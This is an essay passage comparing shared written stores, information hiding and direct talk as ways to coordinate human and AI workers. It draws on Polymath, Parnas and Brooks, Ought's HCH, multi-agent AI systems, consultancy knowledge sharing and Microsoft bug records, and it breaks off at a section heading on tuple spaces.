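Mathematicians often develop a proof by talking at a blackboard, and readers see only the finished version. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, proposed on his blog that a large group could have this kind of informal discussion in public. He was responding to Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who had argued that the internet would allow much larger scientific collaborations. Gowers and Nielsen later described the Polymath project's blogs and wiki in *Nature* as a collective short-term working memory (excerpted in *More on the Polymath project*, Open Access News, 2009).

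Gowers began with twelve ground rules and soon expanded them to fifteen. He wanted short comments with one thought each, even if the thought was tentative or unfinished. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, quotes his guideline that nobody should write anything they had to go away and calculate on paper. The guideline was meant to get everyone to show their thinking, but participants did not follow it strictly.

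The problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The version Gowers started with is about strings of *n* symbols, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. There are 3<sup>*n*</sup> such strings. A template such as 1*x*2*x* produces three of them, 1121, 1222 and 1323, when *x* is 1, 2 and 3. These three strings form a "combinatorial line", similar to a winning row in a many-dimensional game of noughts and crosses. The theorem states that for any fixed fraction δ greater than zero, if *n* is large enough, every collection of at least δ × 3<sup>*n*</sup> strings contains a complete line. Mathematicians had had a proof since 1991, but it used sophisticated tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers asked for a more elementary proof, or an explanation of why the approach he had in mind was unlikely to work.

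The discussion began on 1 February. Early contributors included Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, and Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona, according to the Mathematical Association of America (2009). Within six weeks Gowers announced that the group had an elementary proof, which could be extended to the full theorem for any number of symbols. The successful approach differed from the one he had proposed, Science News reported in *Mathematics by collaboration*. This is some evidence for making unfinished ideas public, since a leader who had divided the work in advance would have used the wrong plan.

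The participants wrote about 800 substantive comments in those weeks, totaling 170,000 words. The average was about 210 words, so many comments contained more than a single quick thought. Estimates of the number of participants vary. Nielsen counted 23 who had made notable mathematical contributions, Science News gave 27, and *How to build the global mathematics brain* (Aron, 2011) gave 39. These are all large numbers for a mathematical collaboration, but according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, much of the work came from a core of six professional mathematicians. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but said the number settled down to a handful whom he already knew personally.

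*The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) analysed who had contributed what. A small percentage of participants created most of the content, but almost all participants contributed something that strongly influenced the work, so even people who commented rarely were worth including. Cranshaw and Kittur also found that leadership was important to the project's success, and they suggested ways for later projects to make it easier for newcomers to join.

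A newcomer arriving near the end would have needed about twelve hours to read the comments at 240 words a minute, and mathematics takes much longer to read than ordinary prose. Nielsen thought the project might not have been able to grow much further without a different design, because following a conversation takes more effort as more people join it.

The leaders spent much of their effort keeping the discussion readable. Gowers numbered the comments so that people could refer to earlier ones. When he and Tao split the discussion into several threads, they gave each its own range of numbers. Participants wrote frequent summaries, and Nielsen set up a wiki for background material and the main insights. Barany reports that Gowers and Tao's frequent assessments of the ideas strongly influenced which ones the group pursued.

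Gowers's guideline was to share intermediate work, whereas the Hearsay-II team learned to keep most of it off the board. This is probably because another mathematician might see how to complete a half-finished argument, but a half-finished grammatical analysis was no use to the program that matched sounds. The bridge workers have different specialities, so in this respect they are more like the programs in Hearsay-II.

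Polymath also differed from the bridge in that its organisers chose not to divide the problem into separate tasks. Everyone could follow the whole discussion, and the main contributors evidently did. The project shows that a group can discuss research informally in writing and in public, but it did not test whether that helps workers who each see only a small part of the problem.

### Talk beside the work

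All of these groups relied on discussion as well as on the shared work itself. Wikipedia has talk pages, the open-source developers had mailing lists and chat, and Polymath was a conversation from the start. One could object that people coordinated by talking, as they would in an office, rather than through the shared work.

The objection succeeds against the strongest version of the claim, that people need only respond to each other's traces, as termites do. An article shows what its editors decided but often not why, and it doesn't show changes that someone is only considering. Talk's share of Wikipedia edits grew as the project matured, which suggests that the need for talk does not disappear over time.

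A shared store can include discussion. A comment on a Wikipedia talk page has an author and a time, and anyone can read it, including people who join years later. The same was largely true of Polymath, although Barany notes that some posts were later edited or removed. On both, people could ask questions and correct misunderstandings without moving to a private channel.

Workers can also put requests directly into the work. One Fire developer saved some code with a note that the feature would be ready once the program had a certain notification. Four hours later, another developer added the notification. Bolici and colleagues counted this as discussion in their first paper and used it in the later one to illustrate coordination through code. It was both, and it was easier than posting a request on the Hearsay-II blackboard.

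These cases cannot show that recorded discussion is enough to coordinate work. The core members of Polymath already knew Gowers, and the developers of Fire sometimes had chats that were not archived. Nobody knows how much the public work depended on these relationships and private chats.

Keeping the discussion also does not make the result easy to check. After Polymath found its proof, the participants still had to turn it into a conventional paper, which took longer because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. A reader can tell from the comment numbers what had appeared before each contribution, but not which of those comments its author had read. A mathematician could check the result from the paper alone, because a written proof contains everything needed to judge it. The ninth worker's load figure would similarly need a short statement of the steel grade, where it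 came from and how the calculation used it, so that a reviewer would not have to read the conversation that produced the figure.

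## The case for keeping workers apart

If a reviewer can check the ninth worker's load figure from a short statement of its inputs, that worker may need little more than the statement to produce the figure. Some people argue that a worker should see only what its own part requires. Programmers were already debating this around 1970, after IBM had tried the opposite on a very large project.

### Five feet of paper

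Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He blames many late schedules and bugs on teams that change their assumptions without telling each other. For example, one programmer lets a function become slower because statistics show that programs will rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on that function being fast.

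Brooks wanted teams to communicate in as many ways as possible, including phone calls, regular meetings and a project workbook. The workbook contained all the project's documents, from its objectives to the internal design of each part. Every programmer had an office copy in a loose-leaf binder, so that new pages could replace old ones.

Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. Changes averaged two inches a day, or some 150 pages, which every programmer had to file by hand. At one minute a page, this would have taken each programmer two and a half hours a day. The Manhattan office alone had 100 copies, so its programmers had 15,000 pages to file every day.

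The project then switched to microfiche, which reduced each copy from three cubic feet to a sixth of a cubic foot and saved a million dollars. But Brooks noticed that filing the paper pages, though tedious, had made people read the changes, whereas with microfiche they could update the workbook without reading anything. For later projects he recommended keeping the workbook on a computer, with marks beside altered text and a daily summary of changes, rather like a wiki. That would eliminate the filing, but programmers would still have to read the changes.

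### Information hiding

David Parnas argued in 1971 that showing everyone everything would be a mistake even if reading took no time. Adrian Colyer summarises his paper, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, in a 2016 blog post of the same title. Parnas argued that the real connections between parts of a system are the assumptions built into each part about the others, and that good programmers use whatever information they have. A programmer who notices that another part's list is in alphabetical order may write code that relies on this, and changing the order would then break that code. Parnas did not think programmers could be expected to ignore what they knew, so he wanted the system's designers to control who received which information.

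In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) traces the idea to a lunch at Philips in the Netherlands. Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file involved. Johan drew the layout of a block of data on a napkin. Parnas told them they would regret it but could not explain why. Jan's team put the napkin in a binder and made copies. Months later the layout changed, Johan forgot about the napkin, and the compiler team went on using the old version. The two products did not work together, and it took a long time to find out why.

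Jan got a quick answer from an informal talk with Johan, but writing it on a napkin made it an entry in a small shared store and preserved a detail that was likely to change. Jan did need some information, though, and at the time Parnas could not say what Johan should have given him instead.

While teaching a software course, Parnas divided a program into five parts, or modules, and gave each to a group of four students, who had to write four different versions of it. Any version of one module had to work with any version of the others, which gave 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible programs. The students did not know which combinations Parnas would test, so they could rely only on his description of what each module had to do. He tested 25 combinations chosen at random, and all of them eventually ran. He had no comparison class in which students shared everything, and he had designed the divisions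 himself. The result shows that isolated workers can produce parts that fit together when a skilled person has divided the task.

Parnas (1972), *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, explains what makes a good division, using a program that produces an index. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and sorts all the results alphabetically. "Keep workers apart" also becomes "workers apart keep" and "apart keep workers". A conventional design has one module for each step (input, shifting, sorting and output), and they all use the same tables in the computer's memory. If somebody changes how the tables store characters, every module has to change. In Parnas's design, one module stores the lines and the others call it to get what they need, such as the third letter of the second word, so only the storage module has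 to change.

The tables in the conventional design are a small shared store, and the problem is that every module depends on their layout. Parnas proposed instead that each module hide a decision that might change, which he called information hiding.

Teaching material from Oregon State University states information hiding as two rules: the person who uses a component must get all the information they need and no other information, and so must the person who writes it. Information hiding therefore does not mean telling workers as little as possible. In a 2016 comment on Colyer's post, Parnas complained that people had adopted the idea of withholding code but had not documented what others needed instead.

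By these rules, the ninth worker on the bridge should have known the grade of the steel. But the engineer would have had to realise that the calculation needed it before anyone knew the drawings were out of date. Information hiding relies on someone making such judgements well. Parnas admits that this takes a lot of analysis and that he made mistakes himself. Every module in his index program assumed the data was strings of text, which ruled out a much faster way of sorting. He writes that this flaw had been noticed only once in thirty years.

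Large systems also need a shared guide. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, adds a "module guide", a hierarchical document that helps designers and maintainers find the relevant parts of a system. Like informal talk, the guide helps people find out who knows what, but it does so without revealing the details of each part.

### What Brooks conceded

In 1975 Brooks called Parnas's proposal a "recipe for disaster" because it depended on a complete and precise definition of every interface (the description of what one part offers to the others). He thought a good information system would expose mistakes in the interfaces and help people correct them.

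In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), Brooks wrote that Parnas had been right and he himself had been wrong about information hiding, which he now considered the only way to raise the level of software design. Software built this way is easier to change, and programmers can assemble it from large, ready-made parts instead of writing every line.

Brooks wrote that hiding information could end in disaster, as could sharing it, and that programmers who don't know what is behind an interface may misunderstand it and create bugs. He also reported the argument of Harlan Mills, another advocate of open work, that programmers take more care when colleagues can see their code, and that those colleagues find mistakes.

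The 1995 edition also has a chapter, "Propositions of *The Mythical Man-Month*", that reviews the original book's claims. Brooks had originally written that each team member should see the whole workbook. He now wrote that each should be *able* to see it, and that web pages would be enough. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same chapter that Parnas had completely changed Brooks's mind, because Parnas wanted to deny access. When Parnas was asked in 2016 whether it was harmful to let other teams see a component's source code, he answered yes. Brooks had accepted that programmers should not depend on the internals of each other's work, but he still wanted the project's documents to be open to anyone who looked for them. He based both views on experience and argument, and did not test them against each other.

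### A tree of consultations

Paul Christiano's HCH applies isolation to thinking. The name is short for "humans consulting HCH", a deliberately circular definition. As in Ought's thought experiment, a person who receives a question can consult helpers, who have their own helpers. Everyone answers from their own question and their helpers' replies. One person's helpers are siblings, and they never communicate with each other.

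Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* defines this more exactly. *H* is a person with 15 minutes, *x* is a task, and *f*(*x*, *n*) is a procedure that may call on such people at most *n* times. The simplest procedure asks one person, so *f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*), and can solve only what that person can solve in 15 minutes. In the recursive version, the person can use some of the remaining calls to ask helpers, who can do the same. HCH is the limiting case in which *n* has no upper bound, so real systems can only approximate it.

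One of Ought's examples is the multiplication 351 × 5,019. The person at the top might ask three helpers for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. They reply 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and the person adds these to get 1,761,669. None of the helpers needs to know that the others exist. (Ought also considers a procedure in which one person works for 15 minutes and leaves notes for the next, which is the idea behind its relay experiment with programming puzzles.)

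These limited inputs make each step easy to review. To check the addition, a reviewer needs only the three numbers and their sum. If the final answer is wrong, the reviewer can follow the wrong replies down until they reach a worker who received correct replies and still gave a wrong answer. Nothing the worker's siblings wrote can have affected that answer.

### Pointers and follow-up questions

In the setup described so far, everything one worker tells another has to be short enough to read in 15 minutes. If the task is to sort a list of a million items, the first worker cannot read the whole question in that time. Ought's solution is a pointer, a label that stands for some data without showing it. A worker can open the pointer to read the data, or pass it to a helper unopened. For example, a worker summarising a book might read the first few sentences and give a helper a pointer to the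 rest.

Pointers also help with reviewing, because a log of which ones a worker opened shows what it read. In the bridge example, the ninth worker could receive a pointer to all the repair records and open only the page about the middle spans, so the reviewer would have just that page to read. However, the worker would still need a reason to open it.

In basic HCH, a helper answers only once, but Christiano's stronger version allows a continuing dialogue. In Ought's notation, a worker creates a helper called @1, sends it a message, and gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same helper after that exchange. The worker can send @2 a follow-up question or go back to @1, the helper before it had heard anything. Real people cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought would give each message to a different person, who would read the written record of the dialogue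 so far. Anything important therefore has to be in that record, where a reviewer can also read it.

Workers can also pass on pointers to helpers. The engineer could give the ninth worker a pointer to the fourth, and the ninth could then ask which spans the contractor had repaired. This would be almost as good as a conversation between siblings, and the questions would not change what the fourth told anyone else. But the engineer would have to think of introducing them, and a longer conversation would give a reviewer more to read.

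Ought does not let workers simply edit a common document because that would make it less clear what each worker should do. In a tree, a worker can follow one clear instruction, to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked. If a worker's changes can affect distant parts of the tree without going through the parent, an edit that helps the engineer might confuse the worker studying the foundations.

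Late findings can still spread through the tree if workers can revise their answers. Ought describes a version in which changing an answer marks the parent's work as out of date, and changing a question marks the helper's work. When the fourth worker added the weaker steel, the engineer's page would be marked. Whoever revised that page could then add the steel grade to the ninth worker's question, which would mark the ninth's calculation. The system can ensure that the engineer looks at the finding again, but the engineer still has to see that it matters to the ninth worker.

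### Two correct answers and a wrong conclusion

Suppose the bridge can carry another 60 tonnes. The engineer asks the fifth worker how much weight the tram line would add. The fifth assumes builders will remove the asphalt to lay the track. The track and a tram weigh 75 tonnes and the asphalt weighs 30, so the fifth replies "45 tonnes". The engineer asks the sixth worker whether cars could still use the bridge. The sixth assumes the asphalt will stay and replies "yes".

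The engineer sees that 45 is less than 60 and approves a tram line with cars beside it. But if the asphalt stays, the extra load is 75 tonnes. Each worker's answer is reasonable, and a reviewer who checked them separately could approve both. Only the engineer has seen the two answers together, and neither mentions asphalt.

The engineer could require every reply to list its assumptions. That would help here if the fifth worker realised that removing the asphalt was an assumption, but the developers at Lucent often did not recognise their own assumptions.

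Ought recognises that a tree can fail in this way even when no single step looks like a mistake. It suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data, which helpers could inspect for problems. But those helpers would also see only a small piece at a time, and Ought suspects they could not reason well about such a large structure unless the system had already solved the problem of dividing up difficult thinking.

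The command could also show workers the pages above their own. The fifth worker might then notice the question about cars on the engineer's page and ask about the asphalt. That would make the engineer's page a shared store that the fifth worker could read but not change.

### Research agents and coding agents

In June 2025 two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice about dividing work among agents. Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) appeared on 12 June on the site of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) followed the next day but was not a reply to it.

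Anthropic's system resembles a shallow tree of consultations. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search separately and send back condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal test, it outperformed a single agent using the same model as the lead by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

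Most of this gain may have come from using more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, rather than from the separation itself. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Separate subagents do make it possible to use more tokens, since each has its own limited working memory.

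The engineers also had trouble dividing the work, a problem Parnas would have recognised. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers then had the lead agent specify each subagent's objective, tools, output format and boundaries. They also recommend letting subagents save long results as files and send the lead agent only references to them, much like Ought's pointers, so that details don't get lost as agents relay them.

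Yan begins with an example in which two subagents fail by working separately. An agent has to copy Flappy Bird, a simple phone game, and divides the work between them. One builds a background that looks like a different game, and the other builds a bird that moves the wrong way. Giving both the full original task does not solve this, because they can still choose clashing visual styles. Yan attributes the problem to the unstated decisions in every action. He recommends that agents share their complete working histories, not just messages, and that most developers use a single agent that does everything in order.

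Anthropic and Yan disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic also says that separate agents are poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, including most coding, and that its subagents cannot coordinate with each other. Yan accepts subagents that only answer well-defined questions. An error in one company's list of board members does not affect the search for another company's board, but the bird and the background have to fit together.

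In a September 2025 interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan still opposed dividing coding work among agents because important information gets lost between them. By April 2026 he had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that several agents can usefully work on one task if only one of them writes the code. It also cites a later project in which Anthropic used many agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, of about 100,000 lines. The project went well beyond research tasks, but Yan points out that a compiler has a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

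Cognition's best evidence for isolation comes from code review. One agent writes code and another checks it, finding an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Yan says this works best when the reviewer starts without the writer's context. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and can question instructions that the writer followed. It also has much less text to process, and models make worse decisions as the amount of text grows. The writer then uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which reported bugs to fix. The figures are Cognition's own, and the company gives none for reviewers that shared the writer's context.

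Devin can now also act as a manager that divides a large task among other Devins. According to Yan, these managers tended to assume that their helpers knew things they had never been told, and helpers did not pass messages for each other back to the manager until Cognition did extra work on this. He says it is still an open problem how a helper can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing, which is the situation the fourth worker on the bridge is in.

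## The case for direct talk, and how far reading can replace it

In an office, a worker who makes such a discovery can walk over and tell a colleague. People who favour direct talk doubt that a shared store could replace this, even if everyone contributed to it and read it. Experienced workers know a lot that they have never put into words. They can fit an answer to what the person asking is doing and already understands. They will also say things in private that they would not tell the group. The fourth worker on the bridge might admit to the ninth that the date of the repair is partly a guess, but still write "1961" in the official list.

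### Storing knowledge or connecting people

Management consultancies sell what their staff know, so they were among the first companies to spend heavily on sharing it. Hansen, Nohria and Tierney (1999), in *What's Your Strategy for Managing Knowledge?*, found that consultancies did this in two ways. Some mainly wrote knowledge down and kept it in databases, which the article calls codification. Others mainly put people in touch with each other, which it calls personalization.

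Ernst & Young relied on databases. Randall Love, a partner in Los Angeles, was bidding to install an information system for a manufacturer in an industry new to him. Other teams in the firm had done similar projects, so he searched the database and found their presentations, technical specifications and training materials, which he could use without talking to the people who wrote them. He closed the sale in two months instead of the usual four to six, and the article says the documents saved his team and the client a year of work.

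Bain relied on conversation. Marcia Blenko, a partner in London, had to work out how a British financial institution could expand. She left voicemails for partners she knew, looked for others in the firm's staff directory, and eventually reached nine partners and several managers who had developed growth strategies for similar clients. Her team consulted them regularly over the next four months.

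Hansen and colleagues argue that each approach suited the firm's business. Ernst & Young solved similar problems repeatedly, while Bain's clients paid for answers to unusual ones. The consultancies stored documents from past projects, which help most when a new project resembles an old one. Hearsay-II's blackboard instead held findings about the task in progress, so its lesson seems to be the opposite, that a shared store is most useful when nobody yet knows how to do the task.

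In the 1980s Bain had also built a library of old presentations so that consultants could learn from past work without contacting the teams that did it. One partner complained that it offered "a picture of a cake without giving out the recipe". The slides contained the solutions but not the reasoning behind them.

Hewlett-Packard had a similar problem when it wanted its other divisions to adopt the interface of a successful new oscilloscope. Executives considered a written report, but thought the knowledge was too subtle for one and that answering all the divisions' questions in writing would take far too long. Instead, they sent engineers to meetings around the world, at an estimated cost of $1 million. The engineers could presumably have answered many of the questions in writing, one at a time, but they could not have predicted and answered them all in advance.

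Xerox tried to put its repair technicians' know-how into a program built into its copiers, but the technicians could not solve problems with the program alone. The designers investigated and found that technicians learned from each other by telling stories about machines they had fixed.

These are anecdotes, and Tierney headed Bain, one of the article's main examples. The article recommends that companies do about 80% of their knowledge sharing one way and 20% the other, and warns against trying to excel at both. KMWorld's *Don't fall for that false dichotomy! Codification vs. personalization* (2001) objected to treating the two as a choice. Even the firms that relied on conversation kept documents, which their consultants read to learn the basics of a topic and to find out whom to call.

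### What sales teams got from documents and advice

Haas and Hansen (2007), in *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits*, later tested the contrast with data from teams preparing bids for new contracts at a large American consultancy. Team leaders expected both good documents and good advice to save time, improve the bid and impress the client. The firm's senior leaders had spent a lot on databases and were keen to see the benefits confirmed.

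The researchers surveyed the team leaders of 259 randomly sampled recent bids and got complete answers for 182. Leaders used seven-point scales to rate the quality of the documents they had taken from the databases and how much rework these needed. They also rated their outside advisers' experience and effort. Later in the survey, they rated how far they agreed that existing knowledge had saved the team a lot of time, and that the proposal was among the best they had seen in the firm.

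Documents saved time. With other factors held constant, each extra point of document quality was associated with 0.36 points more on the scale for time saved, and each extra point of rework with 0.40 points less. A good document that needed a lot of adapting could therefore save no time. Advisers' experience made no difference to time saved, but each extra point of experience was associated with 0.18 points more for proposal quality. A one-point drop in advisers' effort was associated with 0.17 points less for proposal quality, although this result was statistically weaker.

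Haas and Hansen found no direct effect of document quality on proposal quality. Documents seemed to help only indirectly, by saving time, and teams that saved time produced somewhat better proposals. Multiplying the estimates for these two steps gives about 0.05 points of proposal quality for each point of document quality, less than a third of the figure for advisers' experience.

The summary "documents save time, advice improves quality" overstates how certain the difference is. The estimated direct effect of document quality on proposal quality was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as that of advice. The leaders were also judging their own teams, but if their answers had only reflected their expectations, documents would have appeared to improve quality too.

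"Advice" in this study could also involve a lot of work. The average team received about 133 hours of help from colleagues outside it, and advisers sometimes travelled to meet the client. Some of the benefit may have come from that work rather than from what the advisers told the team.

Two other studies help with these weaknesses. Haas and Hansen (2005) measured whether bids succeeded, which does not depend on a leader's opinion. Teams that most needed to stand out from competitors were less likely to win if they used electronic documents. In a field experiment at a sales firm, researchers encouraged some workers to ask a randomly chosen partner for advice in structured meetings. Those workers' sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The experiment is better evidence that talk itself helps, but it did not compare talking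 to the partner with reading what the partner had written.

### Ten bugs at Microsoft

Consultants' databases hold finished documents. A bug database is closer to the shared store on the bridge, because developers and testers record software faults in it while still working on them. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, investigated how much of a bug's history the database contains. They traced ten recently closed Microsoft bugs backwards, nine of them chosen at random. For each, they read the bug record, then emails, specifications and other documents. In all, they interviewed 26 of the people involved.

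The bug records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all of them. Even with every electronic trace the researchers could find, the history lacked important details in nine cases.

They also counted the events they could identify at each stage. Across the ten bugs, automated analysis of the bug records found 103 events. Automated searches of emails and other repositories raised the total to 315, and a person reading all this material and working out the connections raised it to 519. Interviews brought it to 617. About five-sixths of the known events had therefore left some written trace, but only a sixth were in the bug records, where a colleague would look first. A few complicated bugs dominate these totals, and one accounts for 220 of the 617 events.

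The interviews often supplied reasons missing from the records, such as why a tester had reported a fault that she suspected was a false alarm, or why a group had decided not to fix a different fault. That group was meeting every day and spent a minute or less on most bugs. In two cases, teams disagreed about who was responsible for a bug, and the researchers say they could not have understood such disputes without the interviews. This fits the argument about candour, since people rarely write in an official record that another team is avoiding its work.

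A survey of Microsoft staff about the last bug they had helped to resolve gave similar results. The bug's listed owner was driving the work in only 34% of cases and had nothing to do with it in 11%. The cause was described incompletely, inaccurately or not at all in 26% of cases, and the fix in 35%. Only 110 of the 1,500 people invited took part, so they may not be typical.

Aranda and Venolia wanted to know whether an outsider could reconstruct from the records how people had coordinated. This is harder than using the records to do one's own part of the work. For example, the researchers needed an interview to learn why a reviewer was optional rather than required, but a developer can fix a fault without knowing that. A developer does need to know the cause of the fault, though, and the records often lacked that too.

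Direct communication had problems of its own. People who did not know whom to ask emailed whole mailing lists, or kept adding names to a conversation until hundreds were receiving messages that mostly did not concern them. In two of the ten cases, somebody diagnosed the bug correctly early on, but the others ignored the diagnosis among the many emails.

### Watching other people's messages

Some companies have tried to combine the benefits of direct talk and reading by letting staff read each other's conversations. Leonardi (2014), in *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation*, studied a financial services company that introduced an internal social network, where employees could see messages between colleagues that email would have hidden from them. He proposes that the content of a message suggests to other employees what its writer knows, and that who writes to whom shows who could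 introduce them to someone else.

Leonardi tested this with two similar groups of employees, only one of which had access to the network for six months. The company was Discover Financial Services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee "Eavesdropping"*. The group with access became 31% more accurate about who knew what and 88% more accurate about who knew whom, while the other group did not improve. Social Media Today reported that employees posted only about one message a week on average, so people apparently learned a lot from a little reading.

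The experiment compared only two groups, so something else that happened to one of them could have caused part of the difference. It also measured what people knew about their colleagues, not whether they did better work. A later study, *Knowledge Brokering in an Era of Communication Visibility*, supports the theory, but it relied on employees' own perceptions of how visible messages and connections were.

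People still needed to talk after reading. At a telecommunications company, Leonardi and Meyer (2015) found that employees could get knowledge from a colleague more easily if they had seen that colleague's messages to others, even if the two had never been in contact. When the employees came to ask, they already knew something about the person and the subject. The strategy consultants used documents in much the same way.

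### Comparing a store with talk

A shared store can replace some of the four benefits of informal talk better than others. How well it does so also depends on whether workers can only read entries or can also use the store to ask each other questions and reply. The ratings for each benefit are judgements based on the studies, since no study compared all four.

| Benefit of informal talk | Reading entries only | Reading, asking and replying in the store |
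|---|---|---|
| Useful information nobody asked for | Partial | Partial |
| Clearing up misunderstandings | Poor | Probably good |
| Knowing who knows what | Good | Good |
| Early notice of clashing work | Poor | Slightly better |

A store can contain useful information that nobody comes across. Love found his documents because he had a reason to search for them. At Microsoft, a tester reported a bug, and a developer in another group independently found and fixed it without knowing about the report. The employees Leonardi studied learned things without searching, but they had a stream of colleagues' messages in front of them rather than a database to consult when they needed it.

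Entries alone are poor at clearing up misunderstandings because their writers cannot predict what each reader will get wrong. Replies solve much of this problem, and they can be written. Haas and Hansen counted email as personal advice because the writer knows who is asking and fits the answer to that person's needs. Their results therefore compare writing for a particular person with writing for anybody, more than they compare speech with text. A worker could write the same reply in a shared store, where others could read it. But text has limits. The Lucent developer puzzled by the "blank" errors had to visit the tester to understand them.

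Shared stores are best at showing who knows what. The Microsoft survey suggests using records of actual work for this, because the official owner of a bug was often the wrong person to ask. The employees Leonardi studied learned who knew what from messages their colleagues were already sending, so nobody had to keep a list of experts up to date.

Written records are weakest at giving early notice of clashes, because people tend to record work after they have begun it. In the Microsoft survey, 9% of bugs had been under discussion for at least a week before anybody reported them, and 3% for at least a month. Public questions may help a little by showing what someone is about to do. Talk is also unreliable for this purpose. The two Lucent developers discovered their contradictory assumptions by chance, and other pairs presumably never had the conversation.

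### Which findings would apply to AI workers

All these studies are about people, so applying them to AI workers is an inference. Tacit skill is probably the largest difference. A Xerox technician had learned to do things he could not fully explain to a colleague, whereas sibling AI workers are often copies of the same model and so start with the same skills. Their knowledge differs mainly because of what each has read and done during the task, and most of that already exists as text. This is less true if the siblings are different models. The text may also leave out the reasons for a decision, as it did with the mismatched bird and background in Yan's example.

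Several of the human findings concern motivation or status. Haas and Hansen's teams depended on advisers who were willing to make an effort, and Bain based as much as a quarter of a partner's pay on the help they gave colleagues. AI workers do not usually need such incentives to answer a question. Experienced advisers also made the sales teams look more competent to clients, which would not matter to another program. It is less clear whether the findings on candour carry over, because models may also write differently when they expect others to read their work.

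AI workers probably have to rework what they read too. A document written for another purpose still needs adapting, and reading it uses some of a model's limited working memory.

Aranda and Venolia suggest that the record may be closer to the real history where people communicate almost entirely in writing and keep all of it, as in some open-source projects. Groups of AI agents could easily work this way. With no corridor conversations to miss, the written traces might cover nearly all the events instead of five-sixths. But a complete archive can still be hard to search. At Microsoft, most of the written evidence was outside the bug records, and finding it took automated searches followed by careful human reading. An AI worker looking for the steel grade in everything its siblings had written would face a similar search.

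Leonardi's result is harder to transfer to agents. The employees he studied had six months to learn about their colleagues, at roughly one message per person per week. Agents can write far more than that in an hour, and many start each task with no memory of the last one. They might do better with a short directory of who is working on what. The parent could write the first version, since it assigned the parts, but someone would have to update it as workers discovered things outside their original instructions.

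The strongest argument for direct talk that still applies to AI workers is that they can ask a question and get an answer fitted to it. They could also do this without a private conversation. The ninth worker could post a question to the fourth in the shared store, and the fourth could reply underneath, leaving both messages on record. Software can also save a worker's state when it finishes, as in Ought's scheme for follow-up questions, so that others can consult the worker later, which a company cannot do with a retired engineer.

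## Whether a shared store needs a manager

The ninth worker may be able to question the fourth in the store, but it still has to decide to do so before it finishes the load calculation. Wikipedia's editors make such choices themselves, by looking at the articles and picking their next job. Hearsay-II had a scheduler, and recognised speech more accurately with it than without. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent tells each subagent what to do. People who build groups of AI agents have recently tried all these arrangements, and they disagree about how much the workers can decide for themselves.

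A manager can create the tasks, choose who does each one, put them in order and decide when the work is finished. A manager can also do some of these jobs without doing the others. The engineer on the bridge, for example, could write out twelve tasks and let the workers pick.

### A second blackboard for scheduling

Hearsay-II's scheduler was a single program, and it could not easily detect that several waiting tasks concerned the same phrase. Balzer, Erman and colleagues (1980), in *HEARSAY-III*, argue that choosing the next step is complex enough to need its own blackboard. Their system was a general framework for building blackboard systems on any subject.

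In Hearsay-III, the main board still holds findings about the problem. When a knowledge source finds something it can act on, the system posts an activation record on a separate scheduling board. The record contains what the system needs to run the action later. Other knowledge sources specialise in scheduling and respond to changes on either board. One might raise the priority of a waiting action, while another keeps track of the highest-rated entries on the main board. This leaves so little for a central scheduler to do that it can be a short loop that takes the first action from a queue, runs it to the end and repeats until the queue is empty.

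On the bridge project, a scheduling program might look for any new entry that contradicts the original drawings and move every calculation based on those drawings to the front of the queue. Whoever writes that rule doesn't have to foresee that the contradiction will be about steel.

Balzer and colleagues had tested the framework on only two small puzzles when they published, and larger applications were still under way. Their early experience suggested that scheduling was difficult.

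*A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (Hayes-Roth, 1985) presented the best-known version of this idea, which became the BB1 system. BB1 had a layered blackboard for control, and it could switch broad strategies while running by changing the criteria for rating waiting actions. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) reports that BB1 could combine three ways of choosing a next step: following a plan with several levels of detail, responding to whatever currently looked promising, and working backwards from a goal. BB1 could therefore follow a plan without giving up the opportunism of Hearsay-II. Its control decisions were also on a blackboard, so a person could inspect why it had done one thing before another.

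Hearsay-III ran each action to completion before starting the next, so two programs could never change an entry at the same moment. Workers who act at the same time lack this protection.

### Taking a task from tuple space

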